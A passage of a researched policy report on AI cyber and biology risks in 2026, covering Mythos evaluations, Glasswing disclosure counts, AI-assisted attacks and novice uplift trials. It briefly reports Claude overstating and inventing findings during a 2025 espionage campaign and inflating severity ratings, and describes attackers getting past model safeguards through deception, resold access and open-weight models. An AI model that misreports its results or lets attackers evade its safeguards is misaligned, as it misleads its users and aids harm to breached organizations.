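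In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities in the month since its launch. Epoch AI's account suggests instead that some evaluators had tested an early internal version, and that Anthropic had given its partners the stronger version on April 7. AISI's first results had therefore underestimated the model that people were already using. Any government test before release could also underestimate a model if the developer submits an unfinished version.

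### A jump in exploiting flaws, but perhaps not in finding them

To check whether Anthropic had exaggerated, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the steady trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the trend's pace, models would have reached its level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

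On newer, harder tests, Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation. Skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched it on several earlier tests, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of those tests used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and that on others both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is therefore weaker evidence about the danger of Mythos Preview than the skeptics supposed.

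The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more mainly because they searched more. The startup AISLE claims that even small open-weight models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showed off. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found just one new flaw, of low severity.

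Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Later data cast some doubt on the claim about better judgment. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. If Claude rates almost every flaw as urgent, maintainers still have to do most of the sorting themselves.

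### The newest models and the rate of growth

Claude Mythos 5 followed in June 2026 and was modestly better. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must complete an attack from start to finish, it succeeded in 36.7 percent of runs, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. The best developer can evidently be well ahead of other large companies, so a rule based on the average model would come too late for the strongest one.

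AI hacking ability was already growing before Mythos. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models had sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. Researchers now find it hard to measure the growth rate precisely because models outgrow the tests. In about a year and a half, CyberGym went from a hard test to one that is nearly useless for comparing the best models. AISI plans cyber ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders, partly because undefended ranges will soon no longer separate the strongest models. A law that named a particular test or passing score would probably need changing before regulators had finished implementing it.

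### Project Glasswing and what defenders gained

Anthropic responded to the danger with Project Glasswing, an early form of vetted access. It launched the project with Mythos Preview, and the founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and small groups of volunteers often maintain. The program later grew to about 200 firms and changed to three levels of access, which security teams apply for. In the meantime, Anthropic had put a filtered model of the same class, Claude Fable, on general sale.

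Some partners gained a lot. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic reported that by May, one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected the number of its patches to keep growing. These companies know their own code and have the staff and distribution systems to act on what a model finds.

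More than 40 security specialists valued these benefits enough to protest when a federal export directive restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes them as saying the directive had "taken the best models away from defenders". In August, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter describing a "defenders' window" for organizations to repair weaknesses that had built up over years. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the signatories also predicted more numerous and complicated AI attacks within months, so they did not expect the window to last long.

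*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, counted 93,450 flaws recorded across the industry in 2026 by early November. Anthropic received public credit for finding 442 of them, about 0.5 percent, and the analysis found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442. Patrick Garrity, who did the count, treats this as evidence against Anthropic's claims of danger. The low number of exploited flaws could equally be a sign of success, since flaws are reported privately so that they can be fixed before attackers use them.

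### How many of the flaws have been fixed

Garrity's better-known figure comes from the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its open-source findings. At the start of November, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, so the share fixed was 4.3 percent of 5,083. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, instead compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings, which gives about 0.6 percent. This comparison is misleading because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings, and many may turn out not to be flaws.

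Anthropic's own count is higher. Its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) lists 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects as patched, or 12.4 percent. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report, while the figure of 217 includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger. Earlier figures, including the May dashboard as recorded by Openwall (2026), show that the direction of the trend depends on which count is used.

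| Date in 2026 | Count | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Dashboard, from Openwall | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| Early September | Ledger, from Garrity | 2,298 | 202 | 8.8% |
| November 2 | Ledger, from VulnCheck | 5,083 | 217 | 4.3% |
| November 2 | Dashboard, from Anthropic | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% |

VulnCheck emphasizes the 15 fixes that the ledger gained between September and November. Over the same period, the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The ledger seems to lag well behind the repairs, so 4.3 percent is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate.

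Even 12.4 percent is low, but a report without a fix isn't necessarily a hole that attackers can use. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside checking, and warns that these may include false positives. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic when he announced the status of 34. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. Also, more than half of the 4,866 entered the ledger after early September, and a careful fix takes time.

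The counts leave out the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, which may be the program's largest benefit. They also don't show whether anyone has installed the fixes. A released patch protects users only after they install it, and until then attackers can use it to find the flaw.

The figures show that people can't check and repair flaws as fast as models find candidates. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of Anthropic's 37,966 findings by November, and Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Its new scanning service moves part of the work to maintainers, many of them volunteers. In October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because it was receiving so many. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project, says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, and attributes this to checking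 each one before reporting it. KIberblick and VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, could both benefit from criticism of Anthropic's approach, but KIberblick's explanation fits Anthropic's description of the bottleneck.

AI has so far helped less with fixing flaws than with finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, which is especially dangerous because the maintainer may then stop looking. Six difficult flaws don't show how well models patch routine ones, but the result is a reason not to expect automatic repair to clear the backlog soon.

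The argument that defenders also gain therefore holds for large companies, but only partly for volunteer projects and the many organizations that depend on them. The gains came while Mythos Preview was closed to the public, so Glasswing is an example of vetted access helping defenders without a general release.

### The cryptographic weaknesses reported to the government

In late 2026, researchers used AI models to find a type of weakness that no maintainer can fix with an ordinary patch. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries had led to the NSA's warning on December 2. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have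 always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that outsiders don't know whether the discoveries break a standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the NSA's warning of a significant threat also covered future quantum computers, and the agency and two other federal bodies denied only an "immediate and widespread threat". That denial would still be true if a few important targets were at risk now.

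These weaknesses are separate from the subject of papers that Anthropic published in the same week, which concern two of the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. The papers contain no practical way to break either standard, though Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. Otto's article, which predates the joint statement, connected the government's warning with these papers. The companies have since explained that the government meant the unpublished weaknesses, which do not affect the post-quantum standards.

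The companies have restricted access to the findings, are keeping their methods secret, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also oppose slowing such research, arguing that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. If so, secrecy gives defenders some time, and how much that helps depends on how quickly they replace their encryption.

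Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies have joined the American call for a faster transition to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their transitions in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. U.S. federal agencies have until 2030, a deadline that an executive order had already moved up from 2035. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company that stands to gain from the transition, expects it to be hardest for critical infrastructure and for organizations short of money and staff. Many of them will probably still be using the older cryptography years after Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped relying on it.

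## Cyberattacks carried out with AI in 2025 and 2026

The evidence on how often people use AI to attack real networks comes from Anthropic, which caught a group of spies using its model in 2025, and from British, Japanese and American authorities, which reported more attacks or data breaches in the autumn of 2026. Tests on simulated networks can't show how often such attacks happen.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

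Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations in several countries. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the ten days after detecting the group, the company closed the accounts it could identify, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

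According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, and decided which stolen data to keep. In Anthropic's two examples, Claude worked for one to six hours while the human operator spent 2 to 20 minutes. The company based its estimate on the number, speed and pattern of the requests, but it doesn't explain how it measured the share of work. The percentage also doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded group of professional spies might have broken into the same organizations without Claude, only more slowly or with more staff.

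There were other reasons for doubt. Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic's report also names no victims and includes no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems, so outsiders can check little of it. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup*, from a professional body for accountants, set the case beside Google research which had found that existing AI attack tools were not very successful and were still being tested.

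Anthropic had a reason to make the campaign sound important, because it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude to counter such attacks. Still, few companies would invent a story about spies using their product, and Anthropic claimed only a handful of successes among 30 targets. The campaign is good evidence that attackers could hand most of the routine work to a model in 2025, but weaker evidence that doing so made them more successful.

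Anthropic has continued to find misuse of its models. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labels for tracked actors under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though some of those actors may not have been involved in hacking.

### What the British, Japanese and American authorities counted

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), written by three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and published on November 24, describes "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gives no number. The evidence was incident reports from organizations in several sectors, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The officials linked these incidents to AI because the attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks",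 software that lets a model carry out much of an attack by itself. Its makers originally intended it for security teams testing their own defenses. Attackers reportedly used one such framework against the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

Three weeks earlier, when the NCSC released its annual review on November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But the officials later said the rise had begun in September. A government that plans to start with light rules and tighten them after real incidents should therefore expect to learn of a change weeks or months late, even when the incidents are common.

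Japan has the best figures. Companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has published monthly totals for breaches through unauthorized access in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily rates below are calculated from those totals.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports affecting over 1 million people |
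|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was about five times the rate in September and nearly ten times the rate in spring. There were also more very large breaches in the first 16 days of October than in the previous six months combined.

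However, these totals count reports rather than attacks. A company and its contractor may both report the same data loss, and one attack on a cloud provider can affect many clients. On November 13, attackers broke into a customer-data service run by Plaid, and the breach affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press' *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company had filed a report, that single attack would have produced more reports than the regulator received from April to mid-October. But Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) suggests that the true scale could be larger, because the totals leave out public bodies and most financial and telecommunications firms.

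Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, gives a much lower count of 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October. That count also rose steeply, by 138 percent from September.

The Japanese regulator's table doesn't mention AI. The link to AI comes from commentators such as the staff of Nippon.com, who wrote in *Double Trouble* (2026) that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools. The timing fits, since the jump came as the NCSC was receiving more reports of AI-assisted attacks. But nobody has published how many of the 830 cases involved a model, and the number could be well below the total.

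The FBI's December 5 warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), has the least information about scale. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, and draws on FBI investigations and reports from the public. The FBI identifies AI use mainly by behavior, such as very fast decisions and quick adjustment after a failed attempt, and in some cases by traces of a particular framework.

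Speed is an imperfect sign of AI use, because ordinary automated tools are also fast and an attacker who used a model slowly and carefully might escape notice. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. It adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian federal networks, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

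### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

These reports can be read as showing that AI is causing more and more harm while the rules stay light, and security companies' experience supports that reading. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, describes a Reuters survey of 16 such companies, which found that breaches had risen by between 30 and 100 percent. Some companies said they were so busy that they had turned away organizations asking for help. Kobie's article opens by saying that breaches have doubled, but only the top of the range supports that. The companies also sell protection, so they are not a neutral sample. The rise is still probably real, because the survey, the NCSC's incident reports and the Japanese totals come from different people counting different things, but its size and AI's part in it are much less certain.

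The other reading of the NCSC's account is that organizations mostly need to follow the advice security experts have given for years, and that a new licensing system for AI models would add little. The NCSC reported that none of the weaknesses was new, that the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that established security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks also generate a lot of unusual traffic, which makes them easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

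The NCSC's findings are good evidence that AI has not made existing defenses useless, but weaker evidence that the harm is small. Attackers can do more damage without new methods if they can cheaply use old ones on many more targets. Breaking into 50 companies instead of five is a large uplift even if every break-in is ordinary. The officials credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability" because they work quickly, search thoroughly and cost little to run.

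Making vulnerabilities easier to find also changes which organizations are at risk. A small hospital with a badly configured server may have been safe for years only because no skilled intruder had bothered to look at it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale. Most attacks are preventable, but knowing this helps organizations with good security teams more than it helps those without them or people whose data a neglectful company has lost.

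### Why a steady share can mean more exploited flaws

The second reading also relies on the small share of newly discovered software flaws that attackers exploit. Researchers and companies record these flaws in a public catalogue, and the security firm VulnCheck says the exploited share has held steady at about 1.4 percent, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. Since AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find, the steady share suggests that attackers aren't exploiting a larger fraction of them.

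But the number of exploited flaws is the number recorded multiplied by the share exploited, and the number recorded has more than doubled. Cornelißen gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 up to November 13. A share of 1.4 percent then gives:

- 2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 674 exploited flaws
- 2026, to November 13: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,403 exploited flaws

That is about 729 more, with seven weeks of the year left. The two totals come from different counters, but using the same counter for both years changes the 2026 result only to about 1,367. The number of flaws that need urgent attention matters more to an overworked security team than the percentage.

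The calculation's accuracy depends on its inputs. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, counted 57,883 new flaws and 674 newly listed exploited ones in the first eight months of 2026 (the match with the 2025 estimate is a coincidence). The site does not divide one number by the other, partly because more organizations may now register flaws, which would raise the total even if software were no less secure than before. It also dates exploited flaws by when a catalogue first listed them, so some may have been recorded in earlier years.

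The list of exploited flaws is incomplete too. Baines (2026) reported in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five flaws in a widely used medical records program within 24 hours of their registration in November. VulnCheck detected the attacks with decoy systems, but almost four weeks later the US government's list of exploited flaws still included none of the five. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded late in the year, so the share for 2026 may still rise.

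A more basic problem with the 1.4 percent figure is that it counts each exploited flaw once, whether the flaw leads to one break-in or thousands, so it could stay the same while the number of victims grew tenfold. The figure does support a VulnCheck researcher's narrower claim in July that AI had so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them. However, that remark, reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), came before the autumn rise and may not hold for long.

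### Which models the attackers used

The attackers in the 2025 campaign used a hosted model, so Anthropic could see the suspicious activity, close the accounts and warn the targets. A law could require every developer of a hosted model to do the same. This duty would have limited the damage but not prevented all of it, since some intrusions succeeded. Prior approval would have helped only if testers had found before release that this kind of deception would defeat the model's safeguards.

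In the autumn attacks, by contrast, attackers were combining the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell access to hosted models without permission), according to the NCSC officials. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Johnson reports that even older open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can be powerful hacking tools for skilled users, and Loui said their safeguards were easy to overcome. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* mentions concern that attackers used Chinese-developed AI, but this is only a suspicion.

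An American license for new frontier models would have done little about old Chinese models that attackers had already downloaded, so the autumn rise is hard to blame on the lack of one. Supporters of light regulation often cite developers' own monitoring as an existing safeguard, but it doesn't cover downloaded models either. Monitoring can cover resold access, because the requests still pass through the developer's computers, and stricter identity checks on customers can also address it. No official report gives the number of attackers who used resold access or the number who used open-weight models, so it isn't possible to estimate how many attacks stricter identity checks would have stopped.

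Rules aimed at the attack software would face the same difficulty as rules on open-weight models. The best-known framework was free to copy, and attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed control pages for the software, 7,596 of which first appeared after October 8. Some of them belong to researchers and legitimate security testers, but the removal didn't stop the software from spreading.

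Better security at the targets works against attackers using any model, whether hosted, resold or downloaded. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so catching those people remains useful. A government could leave decisions about model releases to developers and still require hospitals, utilities and cloud providers to fix known weaknesses quickly. For the attacks the NCSC described, this requirement would probably prevent more harm than a government veto over the release of the next frontier model.

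## Tests and laboratory trials of AI help with biology

Investigators can count at least some AI-assisted cyberattacks, but there is no such record for biological attacks, so researchers have to estimate the danger from experiments. Most are designed to find out how much more an untrained person can do with AI than with the internet alone. Question tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. In written-planning trials, people with and without AI plan an attack on paper, and specialists grade the plans. In laboratory trials, people carry out a harmless task with real equipment. Developers can rerun a question test on every new model, but only a laboratory trial shows whether a model's advice leads to an experiment that works.

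### Question tests against experts

In 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, gave an early sign that AI models could outperform specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model answered 43.8 percent correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists working within their own specialties. That model was OpenAI's o3, and it outscored 94 percent of the virologists, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One of METR's researchers helped run the largest laboratory trial to date.

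SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a clear rise in scores across successive generations of models. Some newer models score lower than older ones in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky questions, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows less. Officials who want to know what a model could do if someone weakened its safeguards would have to test it without them.

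Most of these tests leave out much of what makes research hard. Liu, Ho and colleagues complain in *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 tasks from OpenAI, that biology tests usually consist of narrow factual questions, while real research is often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces another 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. These tasks are more realistic, but they still measure the model's performance rather than that of the person using it.

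In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind a chatbot, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The novices got about 5 percent right with only the internet and just over 17 percent with AI. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers rose a little over threefold. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert score. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so they may do better in their normal work.

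On one long virology problem, AI made no clear difference: the group without it scored 58 percent and the group with it scored 53 percent. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper, so AI's advantage elsewhere may have come largely from finding the right information. But this is only one problem, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of its instructions.

The novices often did worse than the models alone. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent and novices using them scored 25 percent. The novices were evidently not getting all the help available, so their results could improve with practice even if the models stayed the same.

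### Written-planning trials

Someone who answers test questions well may still be unable to make a workable plan. Early planning trials found little benefit from AI. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, small enough to be due to chance. The research organization RAND ran a similar trial with 2023 models and found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI. Anthropic's later trials of its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models found notable help with planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, some earlier studies of how much AI helps had only 8 to 10 participants.

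Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights designed a more careful trial, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned with AI from the start, and another had only ordinary internet search. A third group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second, which separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. Specialists graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it.

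The graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as equivalent to an expert's, but the trial confirmed a material improvement only in plans for radiological weapons, not biological ones. The result may not hold for stronger models, since the trial examined one company's models before release. Planning trials are also limited because nobody carries out the plans, so specialists can only estimate the chance of success.

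### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first published trials in a real laboratory, run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology attempted a harmless task that took about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

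Participants who failed could try again, and by the end four of the five with AI had finished. The paper gives the other group's total as three of five, although its account of the second attempts adds up to only two. With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group at least as large a lead on first attempts about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups.

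Romero-Severson and colleagues treated the pilot mainly as a lesson in how to design such studies. They concluded that the ideal task is one that almost nobody can finish without AI, since otherwise AI has little room to help. Their own task, they found, was too easy. They also reported that in early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The o1 model mostly avoided such errors, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

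### The eight-week trial of 153 novices

A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results for Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effects on biology, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. A random draw assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the draw, and the trial then ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

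The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction from staff apart from safety training. Judges did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as their main measure. They also reported results for each task separately, including one that involved keeping cells alive and growing.

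| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

On the main measure, the number of people who succeeded differed by one between the two groups. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Far fewer people succeeded in both groups, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is fairly good evidence against the very large effect planned for, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

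The other results suggest a small benefit. Participants with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Their success rate was higher, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group. The difference was significant among participants who attended regularly, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who stayed. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

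Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial. Funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and registering the main measure in advance made it hard to choose a convenient result afterward.

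### Why high scores can go with little practical help

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle equipment, which is difficult to learn from text.

Novices may also be unable to ask a good question or recognize a bad answer. The expert who writes a test question supplies the right terms and the relevant facts, but a novice has to work them out. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But using AI more doesn't seem to have helped, because heavier users were no more likely to finish the cell-growing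 task.

Completion rates can also miss partial progress. If a model helps someone through nine of ten stages but they still fail at the tenth, the completion rate doesn't change. Yet that person may be much closer to succeeding, and might finish with a few more weeks or a more skilled partner.

### Why newer models might help more

The models in the Active Site trial also gave a lot of bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at a decision that participants made on a computer before the hands-on part of one core task. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had started their last attempt with an approach that could have worked.

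Twelve people in the AI group completed that task, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so the hands-on work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen a workable approach and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

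Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The trial's result is therefore out of date as an estimate for the models of late 2026. The trial's own report, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, presents it as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. But more than half of the participants with a workable approach failed in the laboratory, and better advice from a model may not fix that. Only a trial with new participants can show how much difference the newer models make.

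### Agents, biological software and laboratory robots

Novices with a chatbot may soon be the wrong group to study, because developers are connecting models to specialized software and laboratory machines. An agent can, for example, run a program that predicts how a protein will behave and use the result to choose its next step. Chan and colleagues explain that such a system can do more than the underlying model alone. On ABC-Bench, a test of biological agents, every agent tested beat the median expert at tasks that included designing DNA and programming laboratory equipment. In three follow-up experiments, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled the intended DNA.

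Robots could weaken the protection that tacit knowledge provides, since a person who can't do the work by hand could ask a machine to do it. Chan and colleagues describe one system that grew cells about as well as people do. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai whose agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. But people built that laboratory, stocked it and dealt with some of its equipment failures, and its developers did not measure whether it helped novices. For now, misusing such a system would require access to a well-equipped laboratory, where other people might notice.

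Specialized biological software is also harder to regulate than frontier models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 percent were fully open source. Many biological tools are probably too small to meet the compute thresholds in frontier AI laws.

Developers who keep a dangerous biological AI tool private but publish its method may also get less protection than they expect, because coding agents might be able to rebuild the tool. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes AISI's test of whether agents can do this from limited published information. Chan and colleagues report, however, that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with laboratory tests confirming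 that it works.

### The lack of a clear danger line

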